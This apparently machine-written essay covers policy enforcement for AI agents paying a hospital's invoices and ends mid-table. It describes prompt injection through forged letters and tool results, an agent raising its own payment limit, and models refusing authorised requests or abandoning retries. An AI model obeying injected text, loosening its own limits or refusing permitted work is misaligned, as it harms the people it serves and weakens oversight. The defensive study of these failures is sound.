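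Progent also has a language model write a policy for each task and update it as the agent learns more. This spares users a lot of work, but it creates a new opening for attackers. A forged letter could lead the model to propose a policy that allows payments to a fraudster's account. Shi and colleagues therefore have the harness compare each new policy with the old one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

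*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

that is, if it allows nothing that the old one did not. Any other update needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that *P′* allows and *P* blocks. If an update lowers the limit for automatic payments from 2,000 euros to 1,500, there is no such call. If it raises the limit to 2,500, a payment of 2,200 euros is a counterexample, and the update has to wait.

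Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that measure how often instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other data can hijack an agent. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which includes banking and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and assumed a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so there was little to review, though a reviewer in an experiment is probably more careful than a busy clerk.

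Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without already knowing which tools to trust. Hand-written rules, which can include that knowledge, reduced the attack success rate to zero.

An organisation may not need a language made for agents. Cedar is an existing language for writing detailed authorisation policies in cloud services and other applications. Shi and colleagues argue that such languages don't suit agents, whose behaviour changes as they work. That objection is fair for an assistant that books a flight and then edits a budget. It is weaker for the hospital, where the limits are the same for every invoice and an established language might work well.

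### A classifier that reads plain language

None of these languages can easily express "hold a payment that looks odd for this supplier". Claude Code's auto mode can take rules like this because a separate language model, called the classifier, reads them and reviews actions before they run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, describes the classifier's instructions as a fixed template in which users can edit three parts: the environment they trust, the categories of action to block, and the exceptions. The template covers how to work out what a command really does and whether the user authorised it.

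The default policy blocks more than twenty categories of action, such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and skipping a review. It allows narrow exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. By default the classifier trusts only the project the agent is working on, so a company has to name any other repositories, storage and internal websites it wants trusted. Anthropic advises companies to describe this infrastructure as they would to a new engineer.

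A hospital could do the same in a few sentences. In its description of the environment, it might list suppliers in the register as trusted, but not letters, even those on a supplier's letterhead. A blocked category could be "payments far above what the supplier normally bills", with an exception for heating bills in winter. Any clerk can write these rules without needing a programmer to define "far above".

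The classifier applies the policy in a fixed order:

1. A hard denial blocks the action, whatever the user has said.
2. A soft denial blocks it provisionally.
3. An exception can lift a soft denial.
4. So can the user, with a message that specifically describes the action.

A general request does not authorise a risky action that the user didn't specify. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Likewise, "deal with the overdue invoices" should not authorise an unusual payment, but "pay the plumber's 640 euros" should.

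By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks sending data to an outside destination with a hard denial. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users who want to send the data anyway must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's prose and the tools' results, so neither a persuasive explanation nor a forged letter can influence the verdict directly. This also deprives the classifier of facts. It would see a payment of 1,200 euros for bandages, but not the lookup result that showed a nine-day-old account. Claude Code lets developers attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier to read, and the hospital would need something similar.

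Even with the right facts, the classifier can misjudge. In Anthropic's early tests, it let through 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the cases Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, it cleared a force-push because the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The hospital should therefore keep exact limits in ordinary rules, which Claude Code checks before it calls the classifier.

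The drawback of that order is that an action matching an allow rule normally runs at once. With rule 5 in place, the classifier would never check a routine payment, even if its details were odd. For the classifier to check those payments, the hospital would have to remove rule 5 and let the classifier decide on any action that rules 1 to 4 do not catch. Anthropic handles a similar problem by suspending very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any shell command, while auto mode is on.

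Rules in plain language are easy to write, but users can still make mistakes in the settings around them. In Claude Code, a custom list of rules replaces the built-in list unless it includes a marker that brings in the defaults. A user who adds one hard denial and forgets the marker removes the built-in protection against data leaks. Anthropic provides commands that print the rules in effect and point out ambiguous entries. A rule editor should show the full resulting policy before the user saves a change.

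### Who owns which rule

Many users write rules that are too loose when left to themselves. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows shell commands without approval. It reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which can do nearly as much. These developers want fewer interruptions, and a clerk with 75 requests a day has the same motive.

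For this reason, the hospital should separate its own limits from its clerks' preferences. The finance director would own rules 1 to 4. Clerks could add restrictions, such as having the agent ask about every payment above 500 euros to a supplier they distrust, and could allow minor actions that the director's rules leave open. If a clerk tried to raise the limit to 3,000 euros, rule 3 would still apply, and the software should explain why.

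Claude Code has a layer of this kind, called managed settings, which administrators write and users cannot override. A deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other level, so users can be stricter than their organisation. An organisation can also make Claude Code ignore the permission rules that users and projects write, as Anthropic shows in a sample configuration.

In Progent, by contrast, the harness checks the highest-priority policy first and moves to the next only if the first neither allows nor forbids the call. A lower-priority policy therefore can't lift a prohibition or tighten an explicit permission. If the director's policy allowed all payments under 2,000 euros, the clerk's 500-euro rule would have no effect. Claude Code's approach is better for the hospital, because a clerk may know something about a supplier that the director does not.

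Auto mode combines the organisation's plain-language policy entries with the user's. Users cannot delete the organisation's entries, but they can add exceptions that override its soft denials. Anthropic therefore tells administrators to put absolute limits in the managed deny rules, which work without the classifier.

Where the rules are stored also matters. Auto mode ignores classifier rules in a project's own folder because any contributor to the project could otherwise slip in an exception. Claude Code applies a project's ordinary allow rules only after the user chooses to trust the folder, but applies its deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent. The hospital should keep its rules where neither a supplier's documents nor the agent can change them, and find out what else can override them. For instance, on a personal machine without managed settings or a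 company login, an add-on that the user installs in Claude Code can approve a call that a deny rule blocks.

### Wrong rules and missing rules

A harness enforces a rule even if the rule is wrong. If the director types 20,000 instead of 2,000 into rule 3, a matched payment of 19,000 euros no longer triggers that rule. If a fraudster gets a bank record changed and waits 31 days before sending an invoice, the first half of rule 4 no longer applies. Even good rules go out of date as prices and suppliers change.

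When no rule covers an action, the harness applies its default. Suppose the hospital gives the agent a new tool that issues refunds, and nobody updates the rules. If the harness blocks by default, it will refuse every refund, and people will soon complain. If it allows by default, it will issue them all, and perhaps nobody will notice for months. Wrongly blocking an action usually does less harm than wrongly allowing one, and the mistake is always easier to find.

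*Progent* has the same weakness despite its formal guarantees. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing policies by hand is error-prone even with tools to check them. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. Progent's comparison of old and new policies addresses this only if somebody examines the expansions it flags.

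Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user may approve the wrong expansion. They also exclude attacks that stay within what the task requires. A false 900-euro invoice from a dishonest supplier with a genuine account and an open order satisfies all six of the hospital's rules, so only someone who knows that the goods never arrived can stop it.

Rules also cannot make an agent act when it should. Siu and colleagues calculated that if a harness had blocked every unauthorised call in their tests, the share of pairs with both answers right would have risen from 49% to only 63%, because the models failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests. When the models gave a reason, it was most often that the data seemed sensitive. To catch an invoice that the agent has wrongly left unpaid, the hospital needs a separate check, such as a daily list of unpaid invoices that are nearly due.

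## Changing the rules without breaking them

A changed rule can take effect almost at once. If a user adds or removes a rule while Claude Code is working, the change applies from the agent's next tool call, as Anthropic documents. At the hospital, a mistyped exemption could release its first payment within seconds and many more by the evening. The hospital should therefore treat a rule change as a change to a live system and follow a procedure:

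1. Someone proposes the change in writing, with one example of an action it should affect and one it should leave alone.
2. Software looks for conflicts, meaning existing rules that cover some of the same actions but give a different answer.
3. Software replays the new rules against past actions and lists every decision that would have been different.
4. The rule's owner reads that list and approves or refuses the change.
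5. The harness stores the new version with its author, approver, date and reason.
6. The new version applies to a small share of the work at first.
7. An exemption gets an expiry date, and a restriction gets a review date.
8. The old version stays available, so that the hospital can restore it immediately.

Examples are quick to write and catch simple mistakes. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match. Codex checks these examples when it loads the file, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. If rule 3 included the example of a 2,500-euro payment that must wait for a clerk, the check would fail if the director typed 20,000 instead of 2,000.

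Some rules conflict on purpose, as rules 4 and 5 do, and precedence determines which one applies. The check is still useful because it warns the author when a new rule will have no effect or will override an old one.

The reason recorded for a rule should let a stranger judge whether the rule is still needed. A successor can verify "The utility's monthly bill is always above 2,000 euros", but not "as discussed". People may seldom revisit the files that hold these rules. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 58% of 6,145 configuration files for AI agents had only one saved version. But two-thirds of the files were less than six months old, and only 31 declared explicit permissions, so this is weak evidence about permission rules.

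The harness can test a new restriction harmlessly by recording which payments the rule would have held, without holding them. Testing an exemption means releasing real money, so the hospital might start with one supplier in ten. It should select suppliers rather than individual payments, because otherwise some of a company's invoices would be held and others released at random.

Restoring an old version of the rules stops further damage, but it doesn't recover money already paid. The harness should log which version applied to each payment, so that a clerk can find every payment made under a faulty one.

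### Replaying a reviewer's correction

Suppose a reviewer notices that Nordmed, a supplier of surgical instruments, has charged for delivery that the order price already included. The reviewer refuses the payment and types "always check this supplier". A model turns this instruction into a rule that holds any payment to a supplier whose name contains "Nordmed", and the harness replays the rule against the 12,000 payments from the last 30 days.

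| Version of the rule | Extra payments held in 30 days | Known overcharges among them | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name contains "Nordmed" | 900 | 9 | 4,500 euros |
| Supplier number is Nordmed's | 360 | 9 | 1,800 euros |
| Supplier number is Nordmed's and the invoice lists delivery separately | 45 | 9 | 225 euros |

The draft rule would have added 30 requests a day to the reviewers' usual 75. More than half of those requests were for payments to a drug wholesaler and a bed-rental firm with similar names, so the next version identifies suppliers by number. The reviewer then explains what was wrong with the invoice, which leads to the last version. If the average overcharge was 60 euros, the nine overcharges cost 540 euros. Only the last version is worth the reviews it requires, even if reviewers catch just half of the overcharges.

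The replay counts only errors that somebody noticed, so before approving the rule, the director should have a clerk read a sample of the 315 Nordmed payments it would let through. The harness must also use the facts as they stood on the day of each payment. Replaying rule 4 with today's bank records will give wrong results for payments made before an account's latest change. The replay also cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal, such as splitting the invoice.

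The hospital should keep the nine overcharges in its tests. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes keeping every failed case in this way. If *S* is the set of tests before a round of evaluation and *F* is the set of cases that failed in that round, the next set is *S* ∪ *F*. A later edit that would release one of the nine payments then fails its test before it can do harm.

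Changes to tools need a different kind of replay. If a test feeds back the tool's recorded result, the new code never runs, so the test result is the same with or without the fix. *Chronicle* (2026) therefore reuses the model's recorded request but runs the tool live from that point on. Its benchmark has only six recorded incidents, including one in which the refund amount came from an order number. The hospital would have to connect the live tool to a test copy of the bank's software.

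### Agent Gym

Agent Gym, a Google Cloud framework, automates much of this procedure. It puts a layer of checks and corrections around an existing agent without modifying the agent itself (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026, *AGENT GYM*). The paper's working example is invoice processing.

After the agent answers, an investigation stage checks the answer against a written rules book. Some checks are ordinary code. Others use a language model, and the system reports a violation only if three separate runs agree. A correction stage then applies rules that experts have approved. Code tests each rule's conditions, such as a supplier's name or an amount, so the same answer always triggers the same rules. A rule may set one field to a fixed value, or it may have a model fill in several fields or finish a case that the agent rejected too early. Agent Gym's method for creating these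 rules would also suit the hospital, although the hospital's rules hold actions instead of correcting answers.

A new rule starts with an expert's complaint:

1. The expert opens a case and describes in plain language what the agent got wrong.
2. A model drafts a rule from the comment, the case, the existing rules and the rules book.
3. Code checks the rule's format and tests whether it matches the expert's case. If it doesn't, the model broadens the conditions.
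4. Code tests the rule on a sample of other cases. If it has unintended matches, the model narrows the conditions, for example by adding a supplier's name or a range of amounts.
5. The cycle repeats up to three times. The expert then sees the rule, with a warning if unintended matches remain, and can approve it or ask for a revision.
6. Before saving an approved rule, the software checks it for conflicts and backs up the existing rules. It records who approved the new rule, when, and for which cases.

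The model can't skip these checks because they are part of the program rather than the model's instructions. Experts can approve individual correction rules, but permanent changes to the rules book or the agent need approval from several administrators.

All of the loop's checks concern the rule's format and when it applies. None tests whether the correction is right, so Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the loop "guarantees rule correctness". Their evidence is a working open-source program with a test suite for its components. They report no accuracy figures, such as how many errors the learned rules fix or introduce, and they have tried the framework only on invoices.

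The test for unintended matches, as described, also has a weakness, because it counts every match other than the original case as unintended. A rule written for one Nordmed overcharge should also match the other eight, but the loop might narrow it until it matches only the first. The expert needs to see the matches and say which are intended.

Experts can switch a rule off without deleting it. Rules don't expire, and the software doesn't yet track how well each one performs. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues plan to flag rules that have matched nothing for a long time and to merge overlapping ones. They would also move very frequent corrections into the agent.

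### Letting a model draft rules

The main argument for letting a model draft rules is that the people who know the suppliers usually can't write formal policies. If every correction has to wait for a programmer, clerks will stop suggesting corrections. The main danger is a draft that loads without errors but allows too much. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a request to let developers read project files. A model might grant access to everything whose name starts with "project-" instead of only the contents of one folder, "project-data".

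Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had Claude translate 372 written access rules into a formal policy language. A single prompt produced fully correct code for 15.3% of the rules, and a sequence of smaller steps with automatic checks raised this to 50.3%. Most of the difference came from rules for which the single prompt produced no code at all, which is easy to notice. On the 77 rules that both methods translated, the single prompt got 74% right and the stepwise method got 91%. The single prompt also made two kinds of error that compiling the code does not reveal. It wrote working prohibitions for only three of the eight rules in this group that needed one, and it dropped qualifiers such as "their own" records, which gives everyone access to everyone's records.

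Translating a drafted rule back into plain language helps to find such errors. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, did this for rules drawn from 714 sentences and had a model compare each translation with the original sentence. The drafts were faithful to 95.7% of the sentences, which left 31 with errors. The check sent about 75 sentences to a person, including 26 of those 31. It would have missed the other five, but the person would have had only a tenth of the sentences to read. The hospital could at least show its director the plain-language version, "hold Nordmed's payments if the invoice lists delivery separately", next to the code.

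Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, also make a new rule earn its authority. A model proposes changes after each round of feedback, and code rejects any policy with conflicting rules. It also measures how many past failures each candidate fixes and how many correct decisions it breaks. A rule that passes still has no effect until enough labelled cases support it. Let *s* be the number of cases it decides correctly and *c* the number it gets wrong. The estimate of its error rate is then a probability distribution,

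Beta(α₀ + *c*, β₀ + *s*),

where α₀ and β₀ represent the assumption made before any evidence. The rule becomes active only while a high quantile of this distribution, a cautious estimate of its error rate, is below a set limit. It loses its authority if later cases push the estimate back up.

With α₀ = β₀ = 1, a 95% quantile and a limit of 5%, a rule needs 58 correct decisions if it has made no mistakes, and 91 if it has made one. With a limit of 1%, it needs 298 correct decisions and no mistakes. A hospital rule that applies twice a week would take almost three years to reach 298. This standard is meant for rules that allow or refuse by themselves. A rule that asks a clerk can be worthwhile even if most of the payments it holds are fine, as the Nordmed rule shows.

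On a mixed stream of three safety benchmarks, VEPA reached an F1 score of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative. (F1 accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) Accepting the model's changes without verification lowered the score by 0.13, while activating verified rules immediately lowered it by only 0.03. These results support letting models draft rules, as long as something other than the model decides which drafts take effect. A model also converts each action into the structured form that the rules apply to, and VEPA's guarantees don't cover mistakes in that step.

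### How permissions widen

People make many rule changes without following any procedure, by clicking "don't ask again" when a prompt interrupts them. In Claude Code, doing this for a shell command normally saves a rule for all future sessions in the same code repository, whereas a similar approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had a shell allow-rule in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of them had one broad enough to permit nearly any code. When clicks are counted as well as written rules, 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing prompts with its classifier,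 and they don't show how often broad permissions led to harm. Some of the sessions without prompts may have run in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers that mode acceptable.

Each of these choices is reasonable for the person who makes it. A developer who has approved the same test command thirty times learns nothing from the thirty-first prompt. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health described a tedious cycle of maintaining lists of approved commands by hand. The user saves time immediately, while the risk is small, comes later and falls partly on others.

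But permissions that seem safe individually can be unsafe together. Suppose a clerk lets the hospital's agent update suppliers' telephone numbers without asking, which seems safe because a person still approves every new bank account. Months later, a colleague lets the agent change a bank account whenever an automated call to the number on file confirms it, which also seems safe because the numbers on file have always been reliable. The pair of forged letters described earlier would now redirect a supplier's payments without involving a clerk. Each permission was safe only because of the check that the other removed, and neither clerk knew about both permissions.

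Agents also keep permissions after they stop needing them, which *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls privilege creep. The paper counts the permissions an agent has but doesn't need at each step of a task, then adds up the counts. In 12 simulated workflows, the total averaged 26 when all permissions were granted at the start. Granting each permission only when the agent first needed it cut the average to 13, all from permissions the agent had finished using. The total fell to zero only when permissions expired after each step.

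In a separate test with a small model, a planted instruction to send a second email succeeded in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three runs with expiring permissions. The expiring version was given the exact requirements of each step in advance, so Yu and colleagues present it as an upper bound on what expiry can achieve.

The hospital can use dates instead. An exemption for a building contractor should end when the building work does, after which the harness requires human approval again. A restriction should not expire automatically, because nobody would notice the gap it left. The Nordmed rule should stay until someone reviews it and finds that the overcharging has stopped.

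### Who may edit what

Owning a rule should not mean being able to loosen it alone. The hospital could divide the authority like this:

| Change | Who may propose it | Who approves it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra restriction on one supplier | Any clerk | Nobody, if the replay shows fewer than five extra reviews a day | Until a review after six months |
| Exemption for one supplier | Any clerk | Finance director | Six months |
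| Urgent exemption at night | Clerk on duty | A second clerk | Until the next morning |
| Higher payment limit or a different default | Finance director | A second manager | Until a yearly review |

The agent may suggest a rule change, but it must not approve or apply one. An agent that hits a limit while paying an invoice could raise the limit to finish its task, without any ill intent. A forged letter could also persuade it to do so. The limit is useful because it holds even when the model is wrong, and that is no longer guaranteed if the model can edit it.

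Claude Code partly enforces this separation. Anthropic says that allow rules in the settings files cannot pre-approve changes to the agent's own configuration. In the normal modes, such a change goes to the user or the classifier, or the harness refuses it. The mode that bypasses prompts removes this protection. Codex may propose a rule when it asks for approval. OpenAI sensibly advises users to review the suggested pattern carefully before accepting it, since a tired user may accept a broad pattern just to get past the prompt.

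The rules need protection from the agent, and so do the facts they depend on. Rule 5 allows payments that match an approved order, so an agent that can create and approve orders can authorise its own payments. Rule 4 depends on the date an account last changed, so the harness should record that date and the agent should not be able to alter it. The past cases used in replays need the same protection, because an agent that can relabel an old overcharge as correct can help a bad rule pass.

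## Retrying, falling back and undoing after a failure

An action that the rules allow can still fail. Retrying will usually get past a brief outage at the bank, but it won't correct a wrong account number, and it may pay the supplier twice after a dropped connection. The harness therefore has to identify the kind of failure before doing anything else.

### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Example at the hospital | Response |
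|---|---|---|
| Transient | The bank's service is overloaded and asks for a later attempt | Retry after a growing delay |
| Permanent | The account number does not exist | Do not retry; correct the request or give it to a clerk |
| Unclear outcome | The bank does not answer within 30 seconds | Find out what happened before sending anything again |
| Refused by a rule | The payment is over the 2,000-euro limit | Do not work around the refusal; get approval or leave the invoice open |

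Error codes often show which row applies. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents recover from faults in six simulated services, such as billing and email. In these services, code 503 (service unavailable) and code 429 (too many requests) mean that the service has done nothing yet, so a later retry is safe. After code 400 with a message about a renamed field, the agent should correct the request. Code 500 is riskier because it reports an error inside the service, which may have carried out the request anyway. The six strongest models in the main test duplicated an action in 8% of cases where the request had succeeded but returned a 500, compared with only 0.5% where it had succeeded but timed out. The harness should treat a 500 after a payment as an unclear outcome.

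Some failures produce no error message. In the 1,920 trials of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, but only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. Asking the model to check after every call did not close the gap. The harness can do some of this checking, for example by confirming that the order number returned matches the one requested.

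Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) classify failures much more finely in *SHIELDA*. They reviewed 55 studies and listed 36 types of failure in 12 parts of an agent system, such as its goal, memory and tools, noting whether each type arises while the agent is planning or acting. A response in their scheme specifies what to do about the failed step, whether the task continues, and how to repair any saved information. For a failed tool call, the harness retries with growing delays and escalates if that doesn't work.

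Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme on one case, in which AutoPR, an agent that proposes code changes on GitHub, was asked to add a reviewer. The agent planned to edit the file that controls its own automated workflow. GitHub rejected the change because the agent lacked permission, and every retry would have failed the same way. The researchers traced the file's name back through the logs to the agent's original plan. They then gave the agent the same goal with an instruction to leave workflow files alone, and it completed a different plan.

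The case shows that the step that fails may not be the step that caused the failure. A bank may reject an account number because the agent misread the invoice an hour earlier. The case is a weak test, however, because Zhou and colleagues wrote the request to provoke this error and analysed the logs by hand, although the finished framework is supposed to do that automatically. They also count the goal as fulfilled, although the new plan only mentioned the reviewer, an invented user, in a text file. The study gives no recovery rate for any of the 36 types.

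### What a retry can fix

If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q* = 0.8, at least one of three attempts succeeds 99.2% of the time. Retrying doesn't help when the account number is wrong, because *q* is then zero and every attempt fails.

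Even for transient failures, the formula overstates the chance of success, because attempts made close together are not independent. If the bank's service is down for a minute, three attempts in the first second will all fail. The harness should wait longer before each retry, perhaps 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and add a small random amount to each wait so that stalled payments aren't all retried at once. If the service specifies a waiting time, the harness should use that instead.

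Only one layer of software should retry. The bank may receive 27 requests for one payment if the model sends the harness three requests, the harness calls the bank's connection library three times for each request, and the library makes three attempts per call.

Leaving retries to the model has drawbacks too. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested six open models that are small by current standards (7 to 35 billion parameters). After a transient error that appeared only in the tool's message, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. A harness can retry a lookup more reliably.

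Retrying payments needs more care than retrying lookups. Li added a layer that silently retried timeouts and server errors up to three times, as many connection libraries do. The share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the layer often repeated completed actions before the model saw any error. A layer that retried only after codes 429 and 503 left the results almost unchanged. The hospital's harness should retry lookups freely, but retry a payment automatically only if the bank has reported that it took no action or if an idempotency key protects the repeat.

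### A payment with no answer

Suppose the hospital's harness sends the bank a request to pay a syringe supplier 700 euros and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The hospital can't tell whether the request was lost and no payment was made, the bank paid but its confirmation was lost, or the bank is still processing the payment and will complete it in a minute or an hour.

If 1% of the 400 daily payments time out, that is four a day. If half of those went through, retrying all four without checking causes two duplicates a day, which cost 1,000 euros at the hospital's average of 500 euros per wrong payment. Never retrying leaves the other two suppliers unpaid. Having a clerk look into all four costs 20 euros, which makes it a reasonable option even before the hospital improves its software.

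The outcome of each response depends on what really happened:

| Next step | No payment exists | The payment went through | The payment is in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it again as a new payment | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid twice |
| Check, and send a new payment if none appears | Paid once | Paid once, if the bank's list is up to date | Paid twice |
| Send it again with the original key | Paid once | Paid once | Paid once |
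| Do nothing | Not paid | Paid once | Paid once |

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn this into a rule. Let *W* be the set of everything that could have happened, given what the harness has seen and what the service guarantees. A retry is justified if

- a valid key prevents a second effect, or
- in every case in *W*, the first attempt has ended without an effect and cannot have one later.

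A search that finds no payment does not meet the second condition, because the payment may be in progress or the bank's list may be out of date. Under this rule, a retry can be unjustified even if it turns out well, because an agent that keeps guessing that the first payment failed will eventually guess wrong and pay twice.

Checking whether an action went through before retrying it is still worthwhile, because it handles the common case where only the confirmation was lost. The strongest models in Li's study nearly always checked, so they duplicated only 0.5% of those actions. When the original request was still in progress, checking was not enough, and they duplicated 56%.

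Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this. Suppose an agent's method always completes a lost payment within time *T*, which requires sending the payment again by then. Now suppose the original is only delayed, by a time *δ*, and the bank's list lags by *λ*. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, every check before the second payment gives the same result as if the original had been lost. The agent therefore sends the second payment, the original arrives later, and the supplier is paid twice.

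Waiting helps only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay. When Li fixed the delay at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before the check gave the right result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait succeeded in only 84%.

A poor status check can be worse than none. Among the strongest models, the duplicate rate was 13% for actions that could not be checked at all and about 30% for actions that could be checked but had no key. Agents usually asked a person when they had no way to check, but when they had one, they trusted its result, which could not show a payment in progress. The harness should therefore give the agent "no payment found yet" rather than "not paid". This leaves open whether that doubt alone justifies calling a clerk.

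### How an idempotency key works, and how it fails

An idempotency key works in four steps:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key for this payment and saves it.
2. The harness sends the key with the payment.
3. The bank records the key as soon as the request arrives, and adds the result when it has one.
4. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the original result without paying again. If the key arrives with a different amount or account, the bank rejects the request.

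In Li's simulation, only billing and one social platform accepted keys at first. When every action that needed a key could have one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of requests that were still in progress, and none of these caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a key and from keys the agent changed, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

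The model should therefore not manage the keys. Liu and colleagues tested which key models would use, with 40 decisions per condition, when the service guaranteed that it would honour the original key. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used the original key every time when no other key was present, but only 10 times when the prompt also contained an invalid "candidate recovery key". When the same invalid key was labelled an "alternative key string", the count was 39. Two larger models made no mistakes in any version. The experiment used only four tasks, but a harness that attaches the key itself avoids the problem with any model.

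The key should stand for one intended payment, such as "invoice 4417, first instalment". A key built from the supplier and the amount would be wrong, because the hospital may owe a laboratory two separate payments of 90 euros in one week. The harness should send the key with the first attempt too, because networks sometimes deliver one request twice without any error. Li's agents had no reason to intervene when this happened, and only a key already attached to the request prevents the second payment.

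Services store keys for a limited time. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the service guaranteed storage for 24 hours. If a payment then times out on Friday and the harness sends it again on Tuesday with the same key, the bank may treat it as a new payment. Before retrying with an expired key, the harness needs proof that the first attempt ended without paying.

A key can also fail within minutes if the bank enforces it carelessly. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, describes a service that looks for the key only among completed payments:

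1. The first request arrives. No completed payment has its key, so the service accepts it and starts processing.
2. The hospital's harness times out and sends the request again with the same key.
3. The service still finds no completed payment with that key, so it accepts the retry and pays.
4. The first request finishes processing and the service pays again, without another look at the key.

The service can fix this by reserving the key in the same step in which it accepts the request. The hospital cannot do that, but it can ask the bank whether a key protects a payment still in progress.

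If the answer is no, a status check can help prevent duplicate payments. Retinraj had a program try all 25,209 possible sequences of up to four recovery steps. With the careless service, a harness that only retried with the original key produced duplicates in 4,110 of them. A harness that also required a status check showing no payment produced none, provided the check revealed payments in progress. When the check wrongly reported those payments as absent, duplicates occurred in 171 sequences. These counts show that either safeguard can fail if the service behaves badly enough, but they are not failure rates, because real agents don't choose their steps evenly from a list.

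### Telling the agent what "exactly one" means

Most of this work belongs in the harness, but the model still decides whether to continue after an error. Retinraj found that this decision can depend on one sentence. In the experiment, an agent had to send an invoice, open a ticket or charge a payment in a simulated service, and the first attempt timed out. The action had either not happened, already happened or was still in progress. The error message was either neutral or contained malicious advice, such as a different destination.

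With the original wording, two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, recovered correctly in only 39 of the 576 episodes where the first action had not happened. In the rest, they left the task undone. With clearer wording, they recovered in all 576.

The clearer wording contained two additions. A definition explained that "exactly one" referred to "the final committed external effect" and not to the number of attempts. A recipe told the agent to check the status, check again if the action was in progress, retry with the same details and key if it was absent, and stop if it was complete. Retinraj then tested each addition separately, in new episodes where the first action had not happened:

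| Instructions | Correct recoveries |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 10 of 288 |
| With the definition | 276 of 288 |
| With the recipe | 288 of 288 |
| With both | 288 of 288 |

The models were evidently able to recover but treated the original instruction as a ban on retrying. A hospital that tells its agent to "pay each invoice exactly once" could likewise avoid duplicate payments but leave suppliers unpaid whenever a request gets lost.

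Malicious error messages also made Luna give up more often. With the definition alone, it recovered in 62 of 72 episodes with malicious messages and 70 of 72 with neutral ones. This gap is small, and the episodes share templates, so the effect may not generalize. The recipe removed the gap. Neither model followed the malicious advice in any episode.

Clearer wording could make agents too willing to retry, so Retinraj also looked for duplicates and found none in the 5,040 episodes with OpenAI's models. But in six of the 1,296 episodes that began with an action in progress, Luna saw that status and sent the request again anyway. All six episodes used the clearer wording. The harness blocked five of the retries, and the service recognised the sixth by its key. When Retinraj replayed the six on the careless service without the harness, all of them produced duplicates. The separate tests of the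 definition and the recipe did not include actions in progress, so they can't show whether either one encourages premature retries.

The jump from 39 to 576 is too large to be chance, but it shows the effect of repairing one ambiguous instruction, and Retinraj wrote the repair after reading the failed episodes. Three Claude models also succeeded in all 720 of their episodes, but they were tested only with both additions, so nobody knows whether the original wording would have confused them. The simulated services ran in memory with short, predictable delays and no crashes or competing requests. The hospital can safely copy the recipe, but it should test its own wording against its own bank connection.

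### Starting again from saved state

A long task may also fail because the harness crashes. To avoid starting over, the harness can save the task's state after each step, including which invoices it has read, which payments it has sent and what answers it has received. After a restart, it continues from the latest saved state.

Saved state shows how far a task got, but that is not enough to decide whether to repeat a payment. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) studied a refund whose confirmation disappears just before a restart. In some versions, the person who started the task also loses permission to make refunds. They ran the same scripted cases on LangGraph and Temporal, two frameworks that save a workflow's progress, and got the same results on both.

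| Policy after the restart | Handled correctly, of 42 | What went wrong |
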